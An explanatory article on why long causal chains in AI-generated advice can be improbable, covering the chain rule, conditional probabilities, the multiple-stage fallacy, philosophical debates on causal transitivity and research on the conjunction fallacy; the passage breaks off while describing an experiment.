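# Long causal chains in AI advice: why a convincing story can be very unlikely, and how to tell

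## What a long causal chain is and how its probability is worked out

A causal chain is a sequence of events in which each event causes, or is said to cause, the next. People reason with such chains whenever they plan. For example, if the road floods, the delivery will be late, and if the delivery is late, the shop will open without bread. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer a request for advice with a causal chain, sometimes one with many steps. Each step can sound reasonable even when the whole chain is very unlikely. The probability theory that explains this is old and takes only a few lines, but people easily forget it when the story is well told.

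An AI advisor is a language model, or an agent built on one, that a person consults before making a decision. Consulting one is already common, at least among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 68% had asked AI for advice, and 82% had used it to look up information. The 68% figure doesn't measure how often they asked or whether they acted on the answer.

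Suppose a bakery owner asks an AI advisor whether to buy a second oven. The advisor predicts that a drought will cut the harvest of a major wheat exporter, which will then restrict its sales abroad. The price of flour will rise by half, a rival bakery will close, and its customers will come to the owner's bakery in numbers too large for one oven to serve. The owner asks how likely each step is, and the advisor gives a probability for each, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.

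| Event | Probability, given all the events above it | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| Drought cuts the exporter's harvest | 0.5 | 50% |
| Exporter restricts sales | 0.4 | 20% |
| Flour rises by half | 0.5 | 10% |
| Rival bakery closes | 0.3 | 3% |
| Its customers come over | 0.6 | 1.8% |

The right-hand column comes from multiplying down the middle one: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.018. By the advisor's own numbers, the story has a 1.8% chance of coming true as told, or about one in 56, even though none of the five events is outlandish. The last number, 0.6, is the chance that the owner gains the customers if the rival has already closed after a drought, an export restriction and a jump in the price of flour. A reader who looks only at that number might wrongly think the owner is more likely than not to gain them.

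### The chain rule

Some terms make the calculation exact. The whole sequence of events, exactly as the story tells it, is the path. A link is one step of the chain, from one event to the next, so the bakery story has five events and four links; the drought has no link leading into it and simply has a probability of its own. The joint probability of several events is the probability that all of them happen. The conditional probability of an event is its probability given that some other event has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) has the standard definition, which for two events A and B reads:

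P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiply both sides by P(A) and the joint probability appears on its own: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). A third event C can then join the pair, with its probability conditional on both A and B, and so on for as many events as the story has. The result is the chain rule:

P(A1 and A2 and ... and An) = P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × P(A3 given A1 and A2) × ... × P(An given A1 and ... and An−1)

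The rule holds for any events, whether or not they cause one another, provided the earlier ones are possible together. Each factor must be conditional on everything before it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated why with three urns in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English translation of an early nineteenth-century book. Two urns hold only white balls and one holds only black, but nobody knows which is which. The chance of drawing white from the third urn is 2/3. If that ball is white, one of the other two urns holds white balls and the other holds black, so the chance of white from the second urn is 1/2. The chance of white from both is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Ignoring the first draw and multiplying 2/3 by 2/3 would give 4/9, which is too high.

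In the bakery story, the 0.3 for the rival's closing should likewise be the chance that the rival closes when the price of flour has just risen by half. The chance that a bakery closes in an ordinary year can be used instead only if the price of flour doesn't affect whether the rival closes.

### How fast the product falls

Since every factor is at most 1, adding a link can never make a chain more probable, although people often judge a story more likely when it has an added detail (the conjunction fallacy). The stronger the links, the more slowly the probability falls. In LibreTexts' *Slippery Slope Fallacy*, Bradley Dowden takes three links of 80% each, from A to B to C to D, and finds that A leads to D only about half the time. Dowden is discussing arguments that a harmless first step will end in disaster, and he considers such an argument a fallacy if the probability of reaching the last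 step is too low.

Longer chains are less likely to be completed. The table gives the probability of completing a chain when its starting event has already happened and every link has the same strength.

| Strength of each link | 3 links | 5 links | 10 links | 20 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

An event with a probability of 0.8 is likely, but a path of five such links fails about two times in three, and a path of ten fails about nine times in ten. For a path of ten links to have an even chance, each link needs a probability of about 0.93. The bakery story remains unlikely even if the owner thinks the advisor was far too cautious and raises all five probabilities to 0.8, because the path then has only a 33% chance.

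The entry for 20 links at 0.9 is Laplace's example. He imagined a report passed along a chain of twenty witnesses, each with a reliability of 9/10, and put the probability of the reported incident at less than 1/8. He compared this drop in probability to looking at an object through panes of glass, where one pane hardly matters but a fairly small number hides the object completely. He thought historians had paid too little attention to this effect, and that many events considered certain would look doubtful if tested this way.

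### The path and the outcome

The 1.8% is the probability of the path, meaning that every event in the story happens. The bakery owner cares about the outcome, which is the last event of the chain, however it comes about. Here the outcome is that the rival's customers come over. They might do so without any drought, because the rival retires, loses its lease, or starts baking worse bread. The probability of the outcome is therefore at least 1.8% and could be much higher. The remaining 98.2% is the probability that at least one event in the story fails to happen, not the probability that the customers stay where they are.

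The distinction matters when deciding whether to buy the oven. Laplace's rule values an uncertain prospect by multiplying each benefit by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose the oven costs 20,000 and would bring in an extra 200,000 if the customers came over, and nothing otherwise. The drought path contributes 0.018 × 200,000 = 3,600 to the oven's value, well short of its cost. To break even, the total probability of the customers coming over, by any route, must be 10%. The drought path accounts for 1.8 percentage points of that. The advisor's story, however long or detailed, gives no information about whether other routes supply the remaining 8.2.

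### True causes and unlikely effects

A sensible owner might object that droughts do cut harvests and expensive flour does hurt bakeries. If every causal statement in the story is true, how can the story be so improbable?

The answer lies in what a causal statement asserts. David Hume defined a cause as something that its effect always follows, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most causes do not meet that standard. Smoking causes lung cancer, and some smokers never develop it. Theories of probabilistic causation therefore start from a weaker idea, that a cause changes the probability of its effect. In the simplest version, C causes E when

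P(E given C) > P(E given not C).

This compares two probabilities but sets no minimum for either, so C can make E many times more likely and still leave E improbable.

A cause can greatly raise the risk of an outcome that still remains unlikely, as smoking does with lung cancer. *The cumulative risk of lung cancer among current, ex- and never-smokers* (Crispo, Brennan and colleagues, 2004) combined data on 6,523 men with the disease and 9,468 controls with national incidence rates. It estimated the risk of developing lung cancer by age 75, leaving aside death from other causes. For men who kept smoking, the risk was 15.7% in the United Kingdom, 14.3% in Germany and 13.8% in Italy, or about one in seven. In Sweden it was 6.6%. For men who had never smoked, it was between 0.2% and 0.6%. In Germany, continuing smokers had about 24 times the risk of never-smokers. Few causal claims in everyday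 advice rest on so large a difference. Even so, a forecast that a given smoker would develop lung cancer by 75 would be wrong about six times in seven, and roughly three times in four for the heaviest smokers in the study, who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day.

The probabilities of the links in a chain multiply. If three links are each as strong as the one from smoking to lung cancer, with a conditional probability of one in seven, the whole chain has a probability of one in 343. Someone who checked the three causal statements one at a time would still find no errors.

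Part of the trouble is wording, because advice tends to slide from general causal claims to claims about particular events. Philosophers call the first kind general causation ("smoking causes lung cancer") and the second actual causation ("Jill's heavy smoking caused her lung cancer"). The general claim names no person or date, while the claim about Jill implies that she smoked and got lung cancer. "Export restrictions raise the price of flour" is general, and a textbook could support it. "The restriction will raise the price of flour, and your rival will close" is about one market and one shop, and no amount of evidence for the general claim makes those events certain.

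### Three faults in a causal story

A causal chain from an AI advisor can be flawed because the sequence is unlikely, because the model made a mistaken inference, or because one of the links does not exist. These problems have different remedies, although people group them together as far-fetched answers.

If the links in the bakery story are real and the probabilities are fair, the story's only weakness is that it is improbable. A model that told the story and gave its probability as 1.8% would make no error. The model would be wrong to present the story as what will happen, or to list the steps without their combined probability and leave the owner to guess it.

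An inference is mistaken when one statement does not follow from another. Suppose the advisor argues that because the price of flour will rise by 50%, a loaf will cost 50% more to make. That does not follow, whether or not the drought comes, because the cost of a loaf also includes wages, rent and energy. Researchers look for such errors in a model's reasoning trace, the written steps by which it reaches an answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "validity" to mean that a line of reasoning is sound, and recommends testing for it with explicit checks, such as redoing the arithmetic or replaying an agent's tool calls, rather than judging whether the steps look plausible. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of such methods, treats a step's validity as separate from its groundedness and its usefulness, but allows that one step can fail in several of these ways. A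 trace can pass all these tests and still describe events that will almost certainly not happen.

Confusing improbable events with bad inferences is understandable, because errors in reasoning also accumulate. Laplace observed that when each inference is only probable given the last, the chance of error grows with the number of inferences until it exceeds the chance of truth. He made an exception for mathematics, where the most distant consequence is as certain as the principle it came from. A better reasoner can complete a fifty-step proof without a mistake and be as sure of the conclusion as of the premises, but fifty uncertain events in a row remain improbable however well anyone reasons about them.

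The remaining fault is to link two events that have no causal connection. For example, the rival may buy its flour from a local mill at a fixed price, so that the world price has no bearing on whether it closes. There is some evidence that models are prone to this error. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) tested three models on health scenarios with too little information to establish that one thing caused another, and all three systematically inferred a cause anyway. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people on three tasks adapted from cognitive psychology. The models inferred unsupported relationships more often than the people did, and drew much stronger causal conclusions from ambiguous stories. Both sets of tasks were designed to tempt the reader into seeing a cause, so they show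 that models are susceptible to the error but not how often they make it in ordinary advice. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) counts a chain's integrity as violated if even one link is non-causal.

A missing causal link usually changes the numbers as well. If flour has no effect on the rival, we should replace the 0.3 with the probability that the rival closes anyway. If that is 0.05, the probability of the path drops from 1.8% to 0.3%. But a sequence can be likely even when a causal link is missing. When air pressure falls, the mercury in a barometer drops and a storm often follows, although the mercury doesn't cause the storm. A drop in the mercury is therefore a good reason to prepare for a storm, but advice to prevent the storm by holding the mercury up would fail.

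## When multiplying the steps gives the wrong answer

Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps gives the bakery story a probability of 1.8%. That figure can still mislead the owner if it is the probability of the wrong thing or if the five estimates are bad.

### Other routes to the same outcome

Suppose the rival has a 10% chance of closing for any reason, drought included. If it closes, the chance that its customers come over is 0.6, as before, and to keep the sum simple suppose they stay where they are if it doesn't. The owner then gains them with probability 0.10 × 0.6 = 6%. That is the probability of the outcome, and it has two parts:

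P(outcome) = P(path) + P(outcome without the path) = 1.8% + 4.2%

The 4.2% covers every other way in which the rival might close.

The decision depends on the 6%. A 6% chance of 200,000 is worth 12,000, whereas the drought path alone was worth 3,600. The oven is a bad buy at 20,000 on either figure, but it is a good buy at 8,000, and an owner who considered only the drought path would wrongly turn it down.

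### Events that depend on one another

If the owner asks about each event in a separate conversation, the advisor will probably give that event's probability on its own, not the conditional probability that the chain rule uses.

| Event | On its own | Given the events above it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought cuts the exporter's harvest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Exporter restricts sales | 0.22 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
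| Flour rises by half | 0.15 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| Rival bakery closes | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Its customers come over | 0.06 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Product | 0.01% | 1.8% | about 180 |

The two columns of probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, the exporter restricts sales 40% of the time after a drought and 4% of the time without one, which averages out to 22%. But the product of the left-hand column is about 180 times too low. The last row contributes most to the error, because 0.06 is reasonable for an ordinary year, when the rival is probably still open, but by that point in the story the rival has closed.

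However strongly the events depend on one another, a path can't be more likely than its least likely event, so the bakery path's probability is at most 6%. The separate probabilities alone don't rule out that it is zero.

Multiplying can also give too high a probability when the steps depend on each other. People may buy less bread when its price jumps, so the 0.6 for an ordinary closure may be too high for a closure that follows a jump in the price of flour. If the right figure is 0.4, the path's probability falls to 1.2%.

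### Errors in the estimates

If the advisor conditions properly but overstates all five probabilities by ten percentage points, the product becomes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.0%, or 2.8 times the true figure. Ten points matter most where the true probability is small, because relative errors multiply. Moving from 0.3 to 0.4 adds a third to the product, while moving from 0.6 to 0.7 adds only a sixth. If the advisor instead understates all five probabilities by ten points, the product is 0.5%.

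Errors in both directions partly cancel. If the estimates are alternately ten points too high and ten too low, the product is 1.5%, close to the truth. Estimates that are all too high or all too low distort the product more, and the distortion grows with the length of the chain. Someone who gives each link 0.9 when the correct figure is 0.8 triples the probability of a ten-link chain and multiplies that of a twenty-link chain by more than ten. The owner should read the 1.8% as "somewhere from half a percent to five percent" unless there is good evidence for the individual numbers.

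### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, thinks people should not use this method at all. In a 2016 Facebook post, he described what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability and multiplies them to get a small number. He objected that this can make almost anything look improbable.

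He blames several habits. People multiply unconditional probabilities, or they try to condition on the earlier stages but adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. They forget that the outcome can happen without every stage on the list. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a motivated sceptic can lower the product by adding stages. If ten stages should each get 0.95 and a cautious person gives each 0.8, the product falls from 60% to 11%. Each estimate looks modest, but together they make the outcome seem far too unlikely.

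Splitting a stage into smaller ones should not change the total probability. The export restriction, at 0.4, could become three stages: a ministry proposes it, the cabinet approves it, and the order takes effect. If the owner correctly estimates each stage given that the earlier ones have happened, the three probabilities must multiply to 0.4, or about 0.74 each if they are equal. An owner who gives each stage 0.5 lowers the probability of the restriction to 12.5% and that of the whole path to 0.6%, with no new evidence about wheat to justify the change.

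Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to pass: "free-for-all", "heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "winnowing", "delegate accumulation" and "endgame". Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

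That alone doesn't refute the forecast, since an event with a 2% chance happens one time in fifty. Yudkowsky tested it better by comparing it with prediction markets, where people bet on events. By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and two more at 50% each should have left him with a 25% chance. His chance in the markets was 74%. The comparison isn't exact, because the bettors had seen how Trump passed the early stages, not just that he had. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that Silver's 50% for each late stage gave too little weight to what passing the early ones would show about the candidate.

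If we replace the last two stages with the market's 74% and leave the other four at 50%, the original forecast rises from 1.6% to 4.6%. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes Silver's later review of the episode, in which he called 2% or 5% too low and thought 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Six equal stages multiply to 10% if each is 68%, and to 15% if each is 73%. Underestimating each stage by about twenty points therefore makes the forecast six to ten times too low.

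Silver thought most of the problem may have been the lack of a statistical model behind the early forecasts, rather than the multiplication, according to Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016), which quotes the same review. The Princeton neuroscientist Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed and added that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time. Silver had also been moving away from his August figure, to 5% in September, about 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January, before any state had voted. Even with two stages already passed by then, four more at 50% each would have given Trump only a 6% chance.

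Yudkowsky's other example supports his argument less well. It was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he added that two failures are little evidence about whether the method usually helps, and that thinking through the steps guards against overoptimistic planning. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised a difficulty that Kaufman's reply doesn't resolve. On Kaufman's figures, the freezing itself has only about a 3% chance of going well. If it did go well, that might be because cryonics had become large and successful, and then the later steps would probably go better too. It would be hard for anyone to adjust some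 thirty probabilities for this.

The objection is therefore strong against a sceptic who picks the stages, treats optional ones as necessary and gives each a cautious number. It is much weaker against the 1.8%, because the advisor chose the five events itself, the numbers are conditional, and other routes don't affect the probability of a given path. Only the worry about middling numbers still applies, and the owner can answer it with evidence about the individual links.

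People can make the opposite mistake with alternative routes. TFD, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it a reverse multiple-stage fallacy: someone overestimates each of many routes to an outcome, and so overestimates the outcome. Suppose the rival could close in ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance. Together they make closure about 10% likely. An owner who can't bring herself to write down less than 5% for any of them gets 40%, and hence a 24% chance of gaining the customers, which would justify buying the 20,000 oven. TFD has rarely seen anyone do this sum explicitly. More often people just call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the overestimate unstated. (Psychologists call the splitting of a possibility into specific versions unpacking, and have tested its effect on experts.)

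### True links that do not join up

A chain can also fail when each link is true but in different circumstances. *ReCo* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes two common ways this happens.

Multiplying the steps can give the wrong answer because of a threshold effect, where a cause produces too little of the middle event to bring about the next. Swimming in the sea makes people swallow salt water, and swallowing salt water causes dehydration, but a swimmer swallows only tens of millilitres and dehydration takes hundreds. Multiplying can also fail because of scene drift, where the middle event means something different in each link. Playing video games leads to disputes, and disputes lead to red cards, but an argument over a video game can't lead to a red card in a football match. Similarly, acne involves bacteria and bacteria cause salmonellosis, but the bacteria are different.

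Such breaks are common when software assembles the chain. Xiong and colleagues took 1,400 English and 2,911 Chinese chains of five events from databases of causal statements, and asked annotators to mark the first link where each chain broke. The counts in their dataset imply that 43% of the English chains and 52% of the Chinese ones had broken by the fourth event. Software had joined these chains by matching similar words, which makes scene drift more likely, so a chain that one author writes as a single story should break less often.

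Checking the links one at a time will not catch the problem. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, which tested chains link by link, acknowledges this and gives the following sequence as an example of a threshold effect:

cold → vasoconstriction → increased blood pressure → stroke → death

Cold narrows the blood vessels, which raises blood pressure. High blood pressure can cause a stroke, and a stroke can kill. But for most people on most cold days, the rise in pressure is too small or too brief to cause a stroke. Someone who applied the stroke risk of patients with severe high blood pressure to everyone who goes out in the cold would greatly overestimate the number of deaths.

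This is the dependence error again. The chain rule requires the probability of a stroke given raised blood pressure *that came from a cold day*, but the person has used the probability given raised blood pressure of some other kind. Conditioning on the previous event alone is safe only if earlier events don't change the probability of the next one once the previous event is known. Statisticians call this the Markov property. It usually fails when the middle event is described vaguely.

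The bakery story avoids one such trap by specifying that the price of flour rises *by half*. Suppose the advisor had written only that flour gets more expensive after the restriction, with a probability of 0.9, and had kept the 0.3 for the rival's closing. Multiplying the steps would then give 3.2% for the whole path. But the 0.3 applies only to a rise of a half, which has a probability of 0.5. If a smaller rise, which has the remaining probability of 0.4, leaves the rival with only a 6% risk of closing, the correct figure is 2.1%. The word "closes" could also cause scene drift, because high costs might make a bakery close on Mondays, but customers change bakeries when one closes for good.

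Language models have had trouble with faulty chains. In *Com²*, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models multiple-choice questions about the long-term result of an event. The models scored between 68% and 84% on plain questions, but between 36% and 50% when one of the wrong answers was the ending of a chain with a fault such as scene drift. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 48%, the same as its GPT-4o. All 16 models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. Some of the answers marked wrong may also be reasonable disagreements, because a small OpenAI model wrote the chains and the questions, and the benchmark treats the most likely outcome as the right answer.

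### Whether causes of causes are causes

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. "Taller than" is transitive, but philosophers disagree about whether "causes" is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the dispute.

The philosopher David Lewis built transitivity into his counterfactual theory of causation. In this theory, one event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, and a cause is any event linked to the effect by a chain of such dependences. He needed the chain for cases where a backup would have produced the effect anyway. For example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds back. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's taking aim, since the second would otherwise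 have fired. But the bullet in flight depends on the first assassin's taking aim, and by then the death depends on the bullet. Taking aim therefore counts as a cause of the death.

The best-known counterexample comes from Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to keep walking, yet it seems wrong to say the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking. In another counterexample, by Douglas Ehring, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire. The salts cause the flame to turn purple, and the purple flame causes something nearby to ignite, but the salts don't cause the ignition.

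Cei Maslen gave a fairly clean solution to the flame example by pointing out that the two statements involve different contrasts. The salts made the flame purple rather than yellow, whereas the ignition happened because there was a fire rather than none. L. A. Paul similarly argues that the effect in one link is the flame's colour, while the cause in the other is the flame's contact with the material. On either account, the effect in the first link doesn't match the cause in the second, and the words "purple flame" obscure this, much as "dispute" did in the red-card chain.

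In the harder case of the hiker, Lewis accepted that the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking, and thought this sounds wrong only because boulders generally stop hikers. Hall proposed two concepts of causation, production and dependence, and held that only production is transitive. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl report Hall's view in *Causes and Explanations*, and define causation in a way that does not make it transitive.

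Advice depends on what an action tends to cause, so we can give it without deciding whether Lewis is right about this one hiker. Even if he is, nobody would roll boulders at hikers to keep them walking, because a boulder makes a hiker more likely to duck but less likely to walk on.

People can be uneasy about calling the first event in a long chain a cause of the last, even when every event depends on the one before. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses an Irish case from 1877, Regina v. Faulkner, in which a lit match aboard a ship ignited a cask of rum. The ship burned, the insurer Lloyd's took a large loss, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The law does not hold people responsible for consequences that remote. The legal philosopher Michael Moore concluded from such cases that causation comes in degrees and can weaken along a chain. The paper formalizes this idea.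 In its account, the insurer's loss is more of a cause of the suicide than the match was, because fewer unusual conditions had to hold between the loss and the suicide.

People's intuitions about causal chains don't reliably reflect these distinctions. Johnson and Ahn (2015), in *Causal networks or causal islands?*, found that people accept that exercising causes thirst, that thirst causes drinking water, and that exercising causes drinking water. They also accept that sex causes pregnancy and that pregnancy causes nausea, but they tend to deny that sex causes nausea, even though both links are strong. In two further experiments, none of the principled reasons for denying transitivity explained these answers. Johnson and Ahn propose that people remember the thirst sequence as a single mechanism but the pregnancy sequence as separate ones, and don't connect events that belong to separate mechanisms.

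## How people judge detailed stories and AI explanations

Each event the advisor adds to the bakery story makes the path less likely, but many readers would find the longer story more convincing. The classic evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested more than 3,000 people for the conjunction fallacy on dozens of problems.

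The best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

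Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people answer an easier question, which is how well Linda fits each description. They call this fit representativeness. When they asked 88 other students how much Linda resembled a typical member of each group, 85% ranked feminists first, feminist bank tellers next and bank tellers last. Average rankings by probability matched average rankings by resemblance almost perfectly (correlation 0.98). When the researchers left out the character sketch and called Linda only "a 31-year-old woman", nearly everyone avoided the fallacy.

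Neither statistical training nor medical expertise reliably prevented the fallacy. When the two statements about Linda appeared in a list of eight, 89% of students with no training in statistics committed it, as did 85% of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses. Training did help when the question put the two statements side by side on a rating scale. Only 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken statistics courses got it wrong, compared with 82% of undergraduates. Practising internists made the same error when they ranked the likely symptoms of patients, including a woman with a blood clot in the lung. Partial paralysis is unusual in that condition and shortness of breath is typical, and most of the doctors thought the two together were more probable than the paralysis. Across five such cases, the average error rate was 91%.

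### Why an added cause is persuasive

Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting problems are closer to what an AI advisor writes than Linda's description is, because they contain a causal chain. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students about events in the following year. Half estimated the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, even though the first flood could have any cause and happen anywhere on the continent.

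That July, the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group gave 0.47% to both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations happening that year. In another pair of questions, participants gave 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller for the oil questions because a big fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

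Part of the effect comes from memory. Students who were asked how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel gave a median answer of 13.4. A separate group gave only 4.7 for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, even though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" is one of these. Words are easier to recall by the ending "-ing" than by an "n" in sixth place. Mentioning an earthquake in California probably helps in the same way, because without it people find it hard to picture how a flood in North America would drown a thousand people.

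Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another problem, 171 students read about Mr P., a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into him by likelihood. Some students' lists included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", and 23% of these students ranked this above his being a drug addict. Other students' lists said he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% of these students ranked that above his being a drug addict. The added motive can only make the statement less probable, because it excludes killings for revenge, self-defence or any other reason.

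Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that Mr F., a man chosen at random from a survey, had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age detail was about Mr G., an unrelated man in the survey, the figure fell to 29%. The two men are equally likely to be over 55, so simply averaging the two probabilities would not explain the drop. Many of the students were responding to the link between age and heart attacks.

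Tversky and Kahneman propose that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely both are together. The conditional probability is higher, which pulls their answer upwards. On this account, an owner reading the bakery story would shift their estimate from 1.8% towards the 0.6 (60%) in the last row. The shift seems to be only partial. When asked for percentages, the students who committed the fallacy said on average that 45% of the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A separate group, asked what share of the men over 55 had had one, said 59%.

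Just supposing that something happens may make it seem more likely. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), the psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed experiments on this and concluded that people who explain or imagine an outcome become more confident that it will occur. He argued that both tasks require people to treat the outcome as true for a while, which affects how they interpret the evidence and what they look for next. This is a problem for anyone using the chain rule. To judge whether the rival's customers would come over, the owner must first suppose the drought, the export restriction, the jump in price and the closure, and doing so may make all four seem more likely.

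### Are these really errors?

The psychologist Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, denied that the answers about Linda break any law of probability. Most statisticians at the time were frequentists, who define a probability as the share of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way. Linda is a single person, so a frequentist would say that the probability of her being a bank teller has no meaning and that no answer about it can be wrong. Gigerenzer added that people do well when asked about frequencies. He cited two experiments by Klaus Fiedler in which 91% and 83% of participants committed the fallacy when they ranked probabilities. Only 22% and 17% did so when Fiedler asked how many people out of a given number fitting Linda's description were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers.

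Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar effect with the heart attack problem. They asked students with no training in statistics to estimate what share of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what share were over 55 and had had one.

| How students gave their estimates | Share who put the combination higher |
|---|---|
| As percentages of the men | 65% |
| As percentages, after first estimating the share over 55 | 31% |
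| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100, after first estimating the number over 55 | 11% |

A small change in the question removed most of the errors. Gigerenzer is right that the fallacy depends heavily on the wording of the question, and that it would go too far to call people irrational in general. Tversky and Kahneman themselves warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people make them in daily life. But AI advisors seldom write "in 11 of 100 bakeries like yours". They usually tell a story about one bakery, and people tend to make the error when they judge a single case.

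The philosophical part of the objection, that single events have no probabilities, is weaker. Tversky and Kahneman also offered 260 students a bet on 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, with $25 for anyone whose chosen sequence came up. The choices included red, green, red, red, red and the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The shorter sequence comes up whenever the longer one does, and can also come up without it. Yet 65% of the students who played for real money picked the longer sequence, which has a higher proportion of green and so looks more like the die. A die can be rolled repeatedly, so the frequentist objection doesn't apply to this bet. The objection would also prevent the advisor from calling the drought story likely, just as it would prevent an owner deciding about one oven from calling it improbable.

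Some critics suspect that people misunderstood the question, because next to "bank teller and feminist", the words "bank teller" might suggest a bank teller who isn't a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the error rate on the rating scale fell from 82% to 57%. The wording seems to explain a good part of the original result, though more than half of the students still made the mistake. A misunderstanding is even less likely to explain the doctors' errors, because 60 of the 62 asked afterwards confirmed that they had taken each symptom to be one of several the patient might have.

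People may also prefer the detailed statement because it is more useful. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation is more informative than a forecast of 3% to 12%, even though it is more likely to be wrong. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that this preference could make the fallacy harder to notice, but argued that it doesn't explain the results, because people also make the same error when estimating numbers or choosing bets.

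The flood estimates are easier to defend, because one group of students estimated the chance of a flood and another estimated the chance of an earthquake causing one. Someone who had never thought of an earthquake learns from the question that a flood could start that way, and can reasonably conclude that floods are more likely than she had assumed. A student who gave 3.1% to the earthquake and flood might have given 4% to floods of every kind, which would be consistent. The comparison shows only that at least one group was wrong, because either 2.2% is too low for all floods or 3.1% is too high for those caused by a Californian earthquake. The same defence applies to the forecasters' estimates about Poland.

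That defence fails when one person judges both statements. The students had the same information about Linda or Mr F. when they rated the single event as when they rated the pair. In a similar problem, 96 students ranked the possible results of a runner's next race. 76% ranked a fast second half *and* a mile in under four minutes as more likely than one of those two results, which can't be right whatever they knew about running.

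A reasonable change to the bakery owner's estimate would be small, however vivid the account of the drought. If she had overlooked the drought path, hearing about it should raise her estimate from 4.2% to 6%. If her estimate already allowed for bad harvests, it should hardly change.

### The same link, alone and in a chain

A chain might also make its individual links look stronger. Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues (2024) tested this on about 320 people from Britain and the United States in *Biased Causal Strength Judgments in Humans and Large Language Models*. In one scenario, described in their second write-up of the experiment, *Chain Versus Common Cause*, some participants read that high interest rates lead to more loan defaults, which lead to more inflation. Others read only that more loan defaults lead to more inflation. In a third version, more loan defaults separately caused both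 high interest rates and more inflation. Everyone then rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely more loan defaults were to lead to more inflation.

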